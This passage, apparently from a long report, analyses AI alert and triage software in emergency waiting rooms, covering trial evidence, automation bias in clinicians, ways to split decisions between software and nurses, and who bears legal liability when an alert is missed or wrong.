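The trial on nurses' notes has the most impressive result, one fewer death for every 250 patients, but this may not apply well to waiting rooms, where nurses write few notes on each patient. The two ED trials show that alerts can speed up treatment when staff know exactly what to do next. Staff send a patient whose ECG shows a heart attack to a catheter laboratory, and they give antibiotics for suspected sepsis. An alert that a waiting patient is "at risk" gives them much less direction.

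Earlier randomised trials were mostly disappointing. Arabi and colleagues list two trials of sepsis alerts in intensive care, with 442 and 417 patients, in which the alerts made no difference to deaths. They also list trials of deterioration alerts on wards that found no significant benefit. The ED evidence is also thin, as only three of the 11 studies in the sepsis review measured what happened after staff received alerts. These were evidently COMPOSER, TREWS and the Thai trial, and the review reports better patient outcomes in two of them.

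### A waiting room with no rapid response team

On a ward, a rapid response team brings critical care skills to a place that lacks them. An ED already has doctors and nurses with those skills, perhaps 20 metres from the waiting room, so a review could start sooner there than on a ward. But those staff are treating other patients, whereas a rapid response team expects to stop other work when called.

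An alert sent to the triage nurse will often arrive while she is assessing someone else. If she spends 80% of her shift assessing new arrivals, this will happen with four alerts in five. She must then either interrupt the assessment to check on the patient who triggered the alert or leave the alert until later. The ward studies don't show which she would do, because their teams didn't have to triage a queue.

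Assigning one nurse to respond is the nearest substitute. In the earlier example of a waiting room with 200 patients a day, the higher threshold produced about 12 alerts a day, or four per eight-hour shift. Responding to them would take 40 minutes at ten minutes each. The nurse could spend the rest of the shift repeating observations on other waiting patients. Even if walking, breaks and interruptions took half of that time, she could complete more than 100 sets of observations at two minutes each. She would find some patients before the software flagged them, and her readings would give it fresh data.

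The department could also call the hospital's rapid response team to the waiting room for any patient with a NEWS2 score of 7 or more. The team would need enough staff to cover these calls, since answering one may delay its arrival on a ward. In New Jersey, rapid response calls rose by almost half among high-risk inpatients alone.

Even an equally good response would save fewer lives among waiting patients than on wards. Before the alerts were introduced in New Jersey, nearly a quarter of the high-risk patients died. If 2% of the waiting patients who trigger an alert would otherwise die, an 18% reduction in the odds of death would save three or four lives per 1,000, compared with 33 in New Jersey. A benefit of that size might still be worthwhile, but a trial would need many more patients to detect it.

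### Alberta's triage physicians

In January 2026, the month after Prashant Sreekumar died, the Alberta government announced that physicians would help triage patients, so that someone in the waiting room could act. The scheme started in November at six hospitals in Edmonton and Calgary. Premier Danielle Smith said on her radio programme that it had taken longer than hoped, Global News reports. The government and the Alberta Medical Association first had to agree on contracts and how the scheme would run.

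A doctor in the waiting room can order a scan for a patient with a normal ECG and continuing pain, read a troponin result and begin treatment, while an alert can only prompt staff to do these things. Mimi St-Georges and Stacey Ross might both have benefited from such a doctor. Smith, however, wants the doctors to treat patients who don't need admission and send them home quickly, or send them to another facility. That shortens the queue for everyone, but a doctor busy with minor injuries won't see a patient who is getting worse unless alerts also reach that doctor and take priority.

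Head Topics' *Alberta ER Doctors Reject Triage Liaison Program as Insufficient* reports that emergency doctors in the province doubt the scheme will do much. Louis Hugo Francescutti of the Royal Alexandra Hospital in Edmonton says the shifts are voluntary and hard to fill because his colleagues are exhausted. He also warns that doctors who assess patients in a crowded waiting room without enough nurses and laboratory support take on legal risk. His hospital, which has the busiest emergency department in western Canada, had no triage physician when the scheme began.

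He also objects that these doctors don't create beds, which is true. The Edmonton man who returned to the waiting room for lack of a stretcher would still have had nowhere to lie down. The objection is weaker for patients who wait because nobody has recognised how ill they are, since a doctor can find them without a bed. Warren Thirsk, another doctor at the Royal Alexandra, says the underlying problem is a severe shortage of health workers. If so, the scheme may only move doctors from the treatment area to the waiting room, and patients already in cubicles could wait longer for decisions.

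The scheme is too new to have results. A hospital that wants to combine it with alerts can send them to the triage physician during staffed hours, with the nurse in charge as the second contact. Because the shifts are voluntary, some will be unfilled, so the software needs the current rota to avoid alerting a physician who isn't on duty.

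## Deciding what software may do without a clinician

If a triage physician's shift is unfilled and the nurse in charge is busy with another patient, an alert may go unanswered. A hospital could let the software act by itself in these cases, for example by moving the patient up the queue. Whether this is safer than waiting for a nurse depends on which mistakes the software and nurses each make, and on whether nurses correct the software's mistakes or approve them.

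### Five ways to divide the decision

| Arrangement | Error it guards against | Error it invites | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only prompts a review | Nobody notices that a patient is getting worse | Staff take the lack of a prompt as a sign of safety | A visit to each flagged patient |
| Software recommends and the nurse decides | A bad suggestion that the nurse can recognise | The nurse accepts bad advice or rejects good advice | A full assessment, plus time to read the suggestion |
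| Software decides unless the nurse objects | Delay while a suggestion waits for approval | A wrong level stands because nobody looked | Very little, unless the nurse really checks |
| Software may raise priority alone but never lower it | A nurse's rating that is too low | Too many patients count as urgent | None for the decision, but more patients to see quickly |
| Software may lower priority or send a patient elsewhere alone | A nurse's rating that is too high | A very ill patient waits, or goes home, without seeing a clinician | Less than any other arrangement |

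Most alerts about waiting patients only prompt a review. TriageGO recommends a triage level, and the nurse decides. Software sends patients elsewhere on its own when, for example, a kiosk directs someone to a pharmacist before a nurse has read their answers.

Software that suggests a triage level can either wait for the nurse to decide or apply its suggestion unless she objects. The two designs can look identical on the screen, since in both she sees the suggested level and can change it. But if she does nothing, the first leaves the patient without a level, which someone will probably notice, while the second puts the software's level into effect. In a department with 200 arrivals a day, a nurse who spends 15 seconds on each suggestion spends 50 minutes a day on them. Letting the software decide by default saves that time only if she stops reading the suggestions, which leaves them unchecked.

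Nurses who use the ESI may raise a patient's priority after triage but may not lower it. Software that may only raise priority follows the same rule.

Letting software send patients elsewhere frees the most staff, but even very accurate software will send away some who are seriously ill. If it redirects 50 patients a day and 1 in 1,000 of them is seriously ill, that is about 18 such patients a year. Nurses misdirect patients too, so a hospital has to know the nurses' error rate before it can judge whether 18 is too many.

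### What a nurse and software catch together

Suppose 100 critically ill patients come to triage. The nurse recognises 66 of them, about the same share as in the Kaiser Permanente records, and the software recognises 75. Each also wrongly flags 10% of the patients who aren't critically ill. If their errors are independent, the software is as likely to recognise a critically ill patient the nurse misses as any other, so it catches three-quarters of the 34 she misses, leaving 8.5 that neither recognises. The last column below assumes a department with 200 arrivals a day, 10 of them critically ill.

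| A patient counts as urgent if | Critically ill patients caught | Other patients flagged | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse is concerned | 66 of 100 | 10% | 19 |
| The software flags her and the nurse always follows it | 75 of 100 | 10% | 19 |
| Either raises concern | About 91 of 100 | 19% | 36 |
| Both raise concern | About 50 of 100 | 1% | 2 |

Letting software raise a patient's priority without a clinician has the same effect as acting whenever either the nurse or the software flags the patient. Each day, this catches about 2.5 more critically ill patients than the nurse alone and adds 17 false alarms, or about seven for each extra patient caught.

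If software may lower the urgency level that a nurse has set, a patient stays urgent only when the nurse and the software both rate them urgent. The department then has 17 fewer false alarms a day than with the nurse alone. But the software also downgrades 16 or 17 of every 100 critically ill patients, after the nurse had correctly rated them urgent. In this department, that is about 600 patients a year. A hospital could reduce these errors by letting the software downgrade only patients whose predicted risk is very low, although it would then save less time.

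If the nurse follows the software, the pair catches 75, the same as the software alone. That's still better than 66, so triage could improve after a hospital buys the tool even if no nurse ever corrects a mistake. The hospital might conclude from the improvement that its human review was working.

The nurse's and the software's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a torn aorta with normal vital signs, for example, can mislead both. If the software caught only 14 of the 34 patients the nurse missed, acting on either would catch 80 instead of 91. In the worst case, the software's 75 would include everyone the nurse caught, and her judgement would add nothing. A hospital can't tell from a vendor's sensitivity figure where its own total would fall between 75 and 100. It also needs to know how often the software catches the patients its own nurses miss.

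### The Mount Sinai comparison

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much nurses' judgement adds to a model's predictions in working EDs. In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses in New York's Mount Sinai hospitals recorded whether they expected each adult patient to be admitted. The researchers compared the nurses' answers for 46,912 visits with predictions from a model trained on earlier visits.

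The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients the hospitals admitted, and the model identified 70.8%. The model's positive predictions were also right more often than the nurses' (60.6% against 52.2%). At a stricter threshold, the model classified 86.7% of all patients correctly, compared with 86.2% when the researchers added the nurse's answer as a vote. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes the published version of the study, which also found no significant gain from combining the nurses' and model's predictions.

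The model's inputs included the ESI level and the triage note, both of which came from the nurse, and the ESI level was one of the three strongest predictors. The study therefore tested whether a nurse's yes or no adds anything to a model that already uses her assessment, so it isn't strong evidence that software can do without a nurse's opinion.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here. Based on the published figures, the hospitals admitted about 19.6% of these patients, so a rule that predicted no admissions would have been right 80.4% of the time. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time, only slightly more often, even though they identified almost two-thirds of the admissions. The voting rule may also have hidden some of the nurses' contribution. It predicted admission only when more than half the votes were in favour, so if the model and the nurse had one vote each, both had to predict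 admission. In the triage example, requiring both to agree catches the fewest patients.

Needing admission is also different from needing urgent care, as the man with the broken hip shows. The study's results are useful for planning beds, its purpose, but they don't show whether software could safely rank the patients in a waiting room by itself. Nover and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a scoring tool outperformed nurses overall but did worse than them when they were confident. A hospital could therefore ask nurses how sure they are and give more weight to objections from those who are certain.

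### Whether clinicians correct wrong advice

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this by showing 35 emergency, surgical and critical care clinicians timed cases of badly injured children. For each child, the clinicians decided whether to give a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure. At the end of some cases, a display recommended an answer, and the researchers deliberately made a quarter of these recommendations wrong.

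Clinicians were right about 55% of the time without help and 64% to 68% of the time with the display. The wrong recommendations did little damage because most clinicians had already decided. When wrong advice appeared, clinicians had already chosen 31 correct answers, and they changed only two of them. Another 12 decisions were still open, and six ended up wrong. The sample is small, but the result suggests that triage is safer if the nurse chooses a level before seeing the software's recommendation.

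Correct advice also helped less when clinicians chose an answer before seeing it. In 66 cases their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, but they corrected only 15 of those answers. A department that makes nurses choose a triage level before seeing the software's advice will therefore avoid some of the software's harm but also lose some of its benefit.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, doctors did worse at diagnosis when some of the AI advice they were offered was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those physicians scored 14 percentage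 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, whose suggestions had no errors. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. Nobody had to use the chatbot, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Both groups were offered AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

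The largest effect comes from a radiology study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and for very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A triage tool that has worked well for months could build the same kind of trust, although its errors might be easier to spot when the patient is in front of the nurse.

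Other studies have found less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found it in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors more serious. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies and found much weaker bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found bias had paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake. But experts can also follow wrong advice in real practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the ECG readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

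Clinicians also ignore good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found this more common than following bad advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, some of them trained in emergency medicine. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access gained only a small part of its possible benefit.

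Human review therefore corrects some errors and adds others, and the balance probably depends on the shift. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, people rely too much on software's output more often when their workload is high, the task is complex and time is short. All three conditions are present in an ED on a busy night, and night shifts may also rely on junior staff. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on software that looks for collapsed lungs, notes that junior readers gain most from correct advice but are also the most easily misled.

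*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's advice doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong answer. A warning about the specific case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's advice with or without information about its accuracy. This information included the model's general accuracy and a traffic light based on how three other models rated the advice in that case. Physicians who saw it scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green when the advice is wrong.

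### When there is no alert

A nurse can disagree with a wrong recommendation, but if the software sends nothing, she may never look for a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested a similar situation with 259 American hospital clinicians. Each decided how to treat nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem that can have several causes at once. They had no software for the first three cases. In the other six, some clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, including wrong ones. The other clinicians used software that withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message leaving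 the decision to them. The table covers the conditions for which the software was wrong or withheld its prediction.

| | No software | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians missed needed treatment about as often as if the software had given them a wrong answer. Yet they had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. Tiredness might explain a little of the difference, since cases without software always came first, but it would probably have increased unneeded treatment too.

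In a waiting room, the lack of an alert is even harder to interpret. It may mean that the patient is at low risk, that her last observations are four hours old, or that her illness doesn't affect anything the software measures. A display could show the time of her last observations instead of a green light. Training may also help. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support software, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with such software may not explain the difference.

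### The case for letting software act

The strongest reason for giving software more autonomy is that waiting for a human review can be dangerous. Mao and colleagues say a triage assessment takes three to five minutes. Suppose 15 patients arrive each hour and one nurse spends five minutes with each, so she sees 12 an hour. After four hours, 12 people are waiting for triage, and the last of them will wait an hour. If checking the software's suggestion adds a minute per patient, she sees only ten an hour. After four hours, 20 people are waiting, and the last will wait two hours.

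No clinician has assessed any of those 20 people, so on such a night the fair comparison is between the software and no review at all. A tool that catches three-quarters of critically ill patients would be a large improvement. If nobody accepts an alert within a few minutes, the software could move the patient to the next free triage slot without setting a final triage level. A false alarm would add about five minutes, the length of one assessment, to the wait of each person the patient passed.

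Some software also seems to recognise urgent patients better than nurses do. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026) compared triage nurses with two chatbots on 1,505 children at an Istanbul hospital in spring 2025. Paediatricians assigned the reference levels, rating 129 children as level 2 and none as level 1.

| | Nurses | ChatGPT-4o | Grok 3 |
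|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 children recognised | 37.2% | 82.9% | 97.7% |
| Over-triage, all children | 12.4% | 9.1% | 36.3% |
| Under-triage, all children | 34.5% | 14.8% | 16.6% |

ChatGPT did better than the nurses on every measure. Grok missed only three of the 129 critical children, but it would have rated about 340 children as critical, so more than 200 would have gone ahead of others unnecessarily. A hospital that let software like this raise patients' priority without a clinician would soon have a queue made up largely of patients marked urgent.

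The reference level for each child was one paediatrician's judgement, and the researchers didn't check how often two paediatricians agreed. Some of the nurses' apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable differences of opinion. The chatbots relied on people to collect the complaint, medical history and vital signs, so they could not have replaced the person at the triage desk.

### What software misses, and what staff may forget

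*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* notes that staff use visual and intuitive impressions of a patient that often never reach the record. In the Fredericton case, Darrell Mesheau's last recorded vital signs were normal, but a colleague was worried about him. If software alone set priority, it would remove the main way such a worry could affect the queue.

Nurses in Istanbul also made good use of a child's history. They recognised 59.5% of level 2 children who had a chronic illness, compared with 28.3% of the others. Aygun and colleagues cite this as a reason for software to support nurses rather than replace them. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because 59.5% is still below ChatGPT's overall figure of 82.9%. The argument would be stronger if many of the 22 level 2 children whom ChatGPT missed were among the 48 that nurses recognised.

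Clinical skills may also fade. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a chatbot simply to get answers may become worse at recognising when a patient is deteriorating and at revising decisions as new information arrives. Most of the papers it cites for this are viewpoints and surveys, so the evidence is mostly opinion rather than measured decline.

If relying on the software does erode nurses' skill, the harm may stay hidden while the software works. Suppose nurses come to recognise 50 of 100 critically ill patients by themselves instead of 66. A department that acts when either the nurse or the software raises concern would still catch about 87, down from 91, but it would catch only 50 when the computers fail. The software could also get worse, because a model like Mount Sinai's relies heavily on the nurse's ESI level, which adds no information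 if it merely repeats the software's suggestion. A hospital can check for declining skill by having nurses triage some patients without suggestions each month and comparing the results over time.

### What nurses, doctors and patients' groups want

Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals who had all used the same software for at least three months. The software recommends a triage level based on the patient's complaint and vital signs, and the nurse may accept, question or override the recommendation.

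Nurses viewed the software more favourably if it suited their work, if they understood the reasons for its output, and if they felt they could question or override it without blame. How well it suited their work had the strongest link. Nurses who rated this one standard deviation higher tended to have attitudes about half a standard deviation more favourable. Among nurses who viewed the software favourably, those who worried about errors and legal responsibility seemed somewhat less likely to plan to keep using it, but this result could be due to chance.

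The survey measured attitudes at one point in time, so it can't show that making nurses feel safer would change their behaviour. Enthusiasm for a tool also isn't a sign of careful review, since a nurse may like it because it saves her from thinking about each case. The question about blame is still worth asking in each department, because a nurse who expects trouble for overriding the software will probably override it less often, even when she is right.

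Mao and colleagues interviewed 18 nurses in Shanghai, who welcomed relief from pressure but worried that the software would misjudge complex cases or leak patients' data. Some feared that an awkward screen would add to their work. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* describes similar concerns at a hospital in Jordan, where nurses mentioned the risk of automation bias, particularly with patients whose culture affects how they describe an illness.

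Clinicians in the trauma experiment differed in how they treated the software's recommendations; 18 said they had considered them and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation, even a wrong one, because it made them stop and think. A surgeon asked whose decisions the system had learned from, and trusted colleagues more because their training was familiar. Several participants worried that going against the software could lose them their team's trust or have legal consequences. A trainee surgeon expected to be more afraid of contradicting it in a real emergency. These views come from a few dozen people and may not represent the profession.

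The Patients Association and Silver Voices fear that kiosks could put older patients at a disadvantage. Their objection applies most directly to software that lowers a patient's priority or sends patients away without a clinician's involvement. Requiring a nurse to see everyone the software rates as minor would address much of their objection, but it would also use up much of the time the software saves.

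### Telling real review from a formality

A hospital can require a nurse to approve every suggestion and still have no real review. To check, it can compare how long she takes when a suggestion matches her own first impression with how long she takes when it differs. If she takes two seconds over both, she probably isn't weighing the disagreement. The software can record how long each suggestion stays on screen, so time alone is the easiest thing to check, but it's less informative because a nurse who has just examined the patient may rightly accept a suggestion in two seconds.

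The reviewer also needs information beyond the score and the software's inputs. For a waiting patient, a real review should produce at least one new fact, such as repeat observations, the patient's answer about her pain, or a note on how she looks. A manager can check this by counting how many of 50 approved suggestions include such a fact.

A nurse's authority to override the software is harder to measure, because she may be free to do so on paper but may still need a doctor's permission to order an ECG or move someone into a cubicle. For each of her last ten overrides, the hospital can check whether the patient's care changed, how long that took, and whether anyone asked her to justify herself. If managers question only the overrides, nurses will learn that agreeing with the software is safer for them.

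The most important question is whether the nurse can tell good advice from bad, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats as the core of appropriate reliance. Her override rate doesn't show this. Suppose the software is right for 85 patients in 100. A nurse who overrides half of its wrong suggestions and 5% of its right ones makes about 12 overrides, and 88 patients end up with the right level. A nurse who overrides 10% of suggestions at random makes 10 overrides, but only 78 patients end up with the right level, fewer than the 85 if she had approved everything.

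Practice cases with deliberate errors can show whether nurses catch the AI's mistakes, without risk to patients. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which isn't about medicine, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A hospital can calculate the same two rates for its nurses. If the rates are nearly equal, review is adding little, even if nurses spend a long time on it.

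With real patients, the cases to study are those where the nurse and the software assign different triage levels. This works only if the nurse records her own level before seeing the software's. The table applies the earlier example to 20 days with 4,000 arrivals, assuming the nurse and the software make errors independently.

| Who rated the patient as urgent | Patients | Critically ill | Share critically ill |
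|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 137 | 99 | 72% |
| Software only | 393 | 51 | 13% |
| Nurse only | 375 | 33 | 9% |
| Neither | 3,095 | 17 | 0.5% |

Patients flagged only by the nurse are critically ill about 16 times as often as those nobody flagged, so her judgement adds information. Software that could overrule her would put 33 very ill patients at risk in under three weeks. If the share of "nurse only" patients who are critically ill were close to 0.5% in another hospital, there would be a good case for letting the software decide more by itself there. If almost no patients appear in the "nurse only" row, the nurses may be choosing the level they expect the software to suggest.

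## Who is responsible when an alert is missed, ignored or wrong

A nurse who expects blame for overriding software has a reason to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong. Whether she would actually be liable depends on how the harm happened and on the country's law. Few cases about hospital alerts have reached the courts, so lawyers mostly have to apply rules developed for doctors' mistakes and faulty products.

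### One patient, four versions

Suppose the 62-year-old woman with the aching chest is having a heart attack, although her first ECG was normal. Three hours into her wait, a full set of observations would give her a NEWS2 score of 6. In three of four versions of the case, no doctor examines her until hour six, and by then her heart is permanently damaged. In the fourth, staff come quickly but give her the wrong treatment.

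To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that someone responsible for their care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused their injury. In England, a nurse usually meets the standard if a responsible body of nurses would have done the same and their reasons withstand logical scrutiny. Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence (vicarious liability), so nurses rarely pay compensation themselves, though their employer or professional regulator may still discipline them. A hospital can also be negligent in its own right, for example in how it organises its staff.

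In a product liability claim against the manufacturer in Britain or the EU, the patient has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this defect injured her. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

| Version | What the nurse may answer for | What the hospital may answer for | What the manufacturer may answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
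| The software stays silent | Observations she should have taken | A threshold set too high, or too few staff to take observations | A fault that stopped the alert |
| It alerts and nobody looks | An alert she was free to answer | No backup for a busy nurse | A message that never arrived |
| A nurse looks and wrongly dismisses it | A review without new observations | Poor training, or too many false alarms | A misleading display |
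| A nurse wrongly follows it | Treatment despite clear signs of another illness | Unsafe standing orders | Errors beyond those it disclosed |

### When the software is silent or nobody looks

If nobody took a second set of observations, the software had nothing new to detect and probably worked as designed, so the claim would be about the missing observations. For her first score of 1, the minimum frequency of observations is every four to six hours, so a nurse who kept to that schedule may not have been negligent. The hospital might have been negligent if a responsible department would have checked a patient with chest pain more often. If a nurse did record the score of 6 but the hospital had set its alerts to start at 7, the hospital would have to justify that choice. If a software update stopped the message from going out, the manufacturer is the more likely defendant.

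A machine-learning model is harder to judge, because it can miss a patient without any fault in the usual sense. A model with a sensitivity of 80% misses one deteriorating patient in five, so a single miss doesn't prove a defect. If it had missed 20 of the last 30 such patients, instead of the expected six or so, the woman would have a much stronger case, but she would need the hospital's records to find out. The manufacturer could argue that people are entitled to expect only the sensitivity it disclosed, and she could reply that patients in the waiting room had not seen that figure. It is unsettled how courts would apply the test to software that everyone knows will sometimes be wrong.

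In the second version, the software sends an alert to the waiting-room nurse's phone and nobody comes. If she read it and carried on with routine paperwork, she was probably negligent. If she was treating someone who couldn't breathe, she probably wasn't, and the claim would then be about why the hospital had nobody else to respond. The hospital may say it couldn't afford another nurse, and courts are often reluctant to tell public bodies how to spend their money. That argument is weaker when the remedy is cheap, such as sending unanswered alerts to a second phone.

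The manufacturer's responsibility depends partly on who chose how the alert is delivered. The Epic alert in Houston appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart. A manufacturer that recommended this design for waiting rooms would be more responsible than one that warned against it.

### When the nurse makes the wrong decision

In the third version, a nurse walks over, hears that the ache is no worse and closes the alert without repeating the observations or calling a doctor. Under the NEWS2 rules, she should have informed the medical team immediately. Departing from those rules without a reason is strong but not conclusive evidence of negligence. A nurse who repeated the observations, did another ECG and asked for a doctor's opinion could also reach the wrong answer, but her decision would be much easier to defend.

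The manufacturer would probably argue that the nurse's mistake, not the software, caused the injury, since the alert was correct. That is a good defence unless the product made the mistake likely, for example by displaying an old set of normal observations beside the alert. The hospital faces the related argument that, if most of its alerts were false, it could have foreseen that nurses would start to dismiss them too quickly.

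In the fourth version, the software labels the woman's fast pulse and low blood pressure as probable sepsis. Standing orders let the nurse give a large volume of intravenous fluid to patients with this alert, and she does. The woman's failing heart can't pump the extra fluid, which collects in her lungs, and she needs a ventilator. The nurse can say she followed the hospital's protocol, but chest pain was a reason to call a doctor first. The hospital has to explain why the standing orders didn't exclude patients with chest pain.

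In many American states, manufacturers of drugs and devices have an additional defence, the learned intermediary doctrine, under which they can meet their duty to warn patients by warning the patients' clinicians. The doctrine assumes that the clinician weighs the warning before acting. That assumption is doubtful if a nurse has two minutes to respond to an alert and has never seen the manual.

### Causation and whether software is a product

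Any of the four claims can fail if earlier or different treatment would not have helped. In an English case from the 1960s, a night watchman died of arsenic poisoning after a hospital doctor sent him home without examining him. The judge found the doctor negligent but dismissed the claim because the man would have died anyway.

English courts ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose the woman's injury is worth £500,000 in compensation. She receives the full amount if an examination at hour three would have given her a 60% chance of avoiding the injury, but nothing if the chance was 40%. French courts and those in many American states can compensate for the lost chance itself. For a 40% chance, a proportional award for the same unread alert would be £200,000.

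In Britain, it is also unclear whether software supplied without equipment counts as a product, because the main statute dates from 1987 and covers "goods". The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume a defect that is too technically complex for the patient to prove.

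The directive also treats a company or hospital as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. This could matter to hospitals that retrain a model on their own patients' data. If the vendor supplies the tools and approves the result, it arguably keeps control. If the hospital's own data team changes the model, the hospital may be liable for a defect. A purchase contract can settle who reimburses whom, but it can't remove the patient's right to claim against the manufacturer.

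### How a logged alert changes the evidence

An alert log can show when a hospital was told that a waiting patient might be getting worse. For example, it might show that the software sent a message at 3:02 p.m., the nurse's phone received it a few seconds later and nobody opened it until 4:10. Without alerts, a hospital can often say that nobody knew. Negligence law already covers what a hospital ought to have known, but a log gives the patient's lawyers an exact time from which to count the delay, so they no longer depend on staff's memories.

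It is less certain that an unopened alert counts as something the hospital knew. The hospital bought the system to receive these alerts, so a court could reasonably say it knew. The hospital could answer that one alert among dozens of false ones gave it very little knowledge. To judge the nurse fairly after a death, a court would need to consider the other alerts she received that shift and what she was doing at the time, as well as the alert that mattered.

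Logs from many shifts create more legal risk for a hospital than a single entry does. If 120 of 300 night-time alerts went unopened for ten minutes in one month, and managers received a report of this, they can't describe the next delay as an isolated lapse. This evidence helps a claim against the hospital, and it may protect a nurse who opened an alert late by showing that her colleagues faced the same problem.

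A log can also be wrong about what happened at the bedside. A nurse may see a patient and forget to record it, or close an alert from the desk without checking the patient. To be useful in a dispute, the log has to include the model version, the threshold and the observations the software used. Without them, nobody can tell whether the software or the hospital's settings were the reason no alert appeared.

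A hospital that avoids alerts to limit its liability could still be held responsible for not having them. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though the industry had not generally adopted radios. A patient could make the same argument about a hospital without alerts. The argument is fairly weak for now, because there is much less evidence that alerts save lives in waiting rooms than that radios could receive a storm warning.

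### The objection that the reviewer takes the blame

Hospitals and vendors often stress that a clinician makes the final decision. Critics object that this can leave a nurse responsible for a system she can't control. She didn't set the threshold or decide how many nurses would work that night, and she can't inspect the model, but her name is on the dismissed alert. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Louis Hugo Francescutti makes a similar complaint about Alberta's triage physicians, without mentioning software. According to Head Topics, he says the government is setting them up for failure.

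A nurse also risks less blame by agreeing with the AI than by overriding it. If she overrides a correct suggestion and the patient dies, the mistake looks like hers alone, but if she accepts a wrong one, she shares the blame with the hospital and the manufacturer.

The usual reply is that someone at the bedside must be accountable. Only a person in the room can notice that the woman has turned grey, ask about her pain and fetch a doctor. If nurses could always defend themselves by citing the software, they would have less reason to look for what it misses. A manufacturer can't take over that duty because it has no one in the room, and compensation comes too late to get the patient examined.

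There is good reason to hold the nurse responsible for what she could do, such as going to the patient, repeating observations and calling for help, but not for an alert that arrived while she was resuscitating someone else or a risk score she could not check. Before switching the system on, a hospital can name in writing the managers responsible for the alert threshold, the staffing and the route each alert takes. If the hospital claims that the nurse's review was a real safeguard, it should have evidence that she had the time, information and authority to disagree with the system.

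Vicarious liability protects nurses from most of the financial cost but not from disciplinary hearings. New Zealand separates compensation from blame more completely by paying people injured by medical treatment without requiring them to prove negligence. A similar scheme elsewhere would spare patients the argument over whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer was at fault. Hospitals would need a reason other than fear of lawsuits to fix unsafe systems.

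### Two triage systems in Hull

Responsibility can be hard to trace even without software. Garth Pretorius, 36, became ill just over a week after an operation in December 2024. Staff at an urgent treatment centre in Goole diagnosed sepsis and sent him to the ED at Hull Royal Infirmary, but didn't start the standard package of early sepsis treatment. The coroner's report, *Garth Pretorius* (Marks, 2026), describes confusion in Hull over an incoming emergency. Staff effectively told Pretorius and 15 other patients to leave. His treatment began about 24 hours late, and he died on 3 January 2025. The inquest found that the delay contributed to his death.

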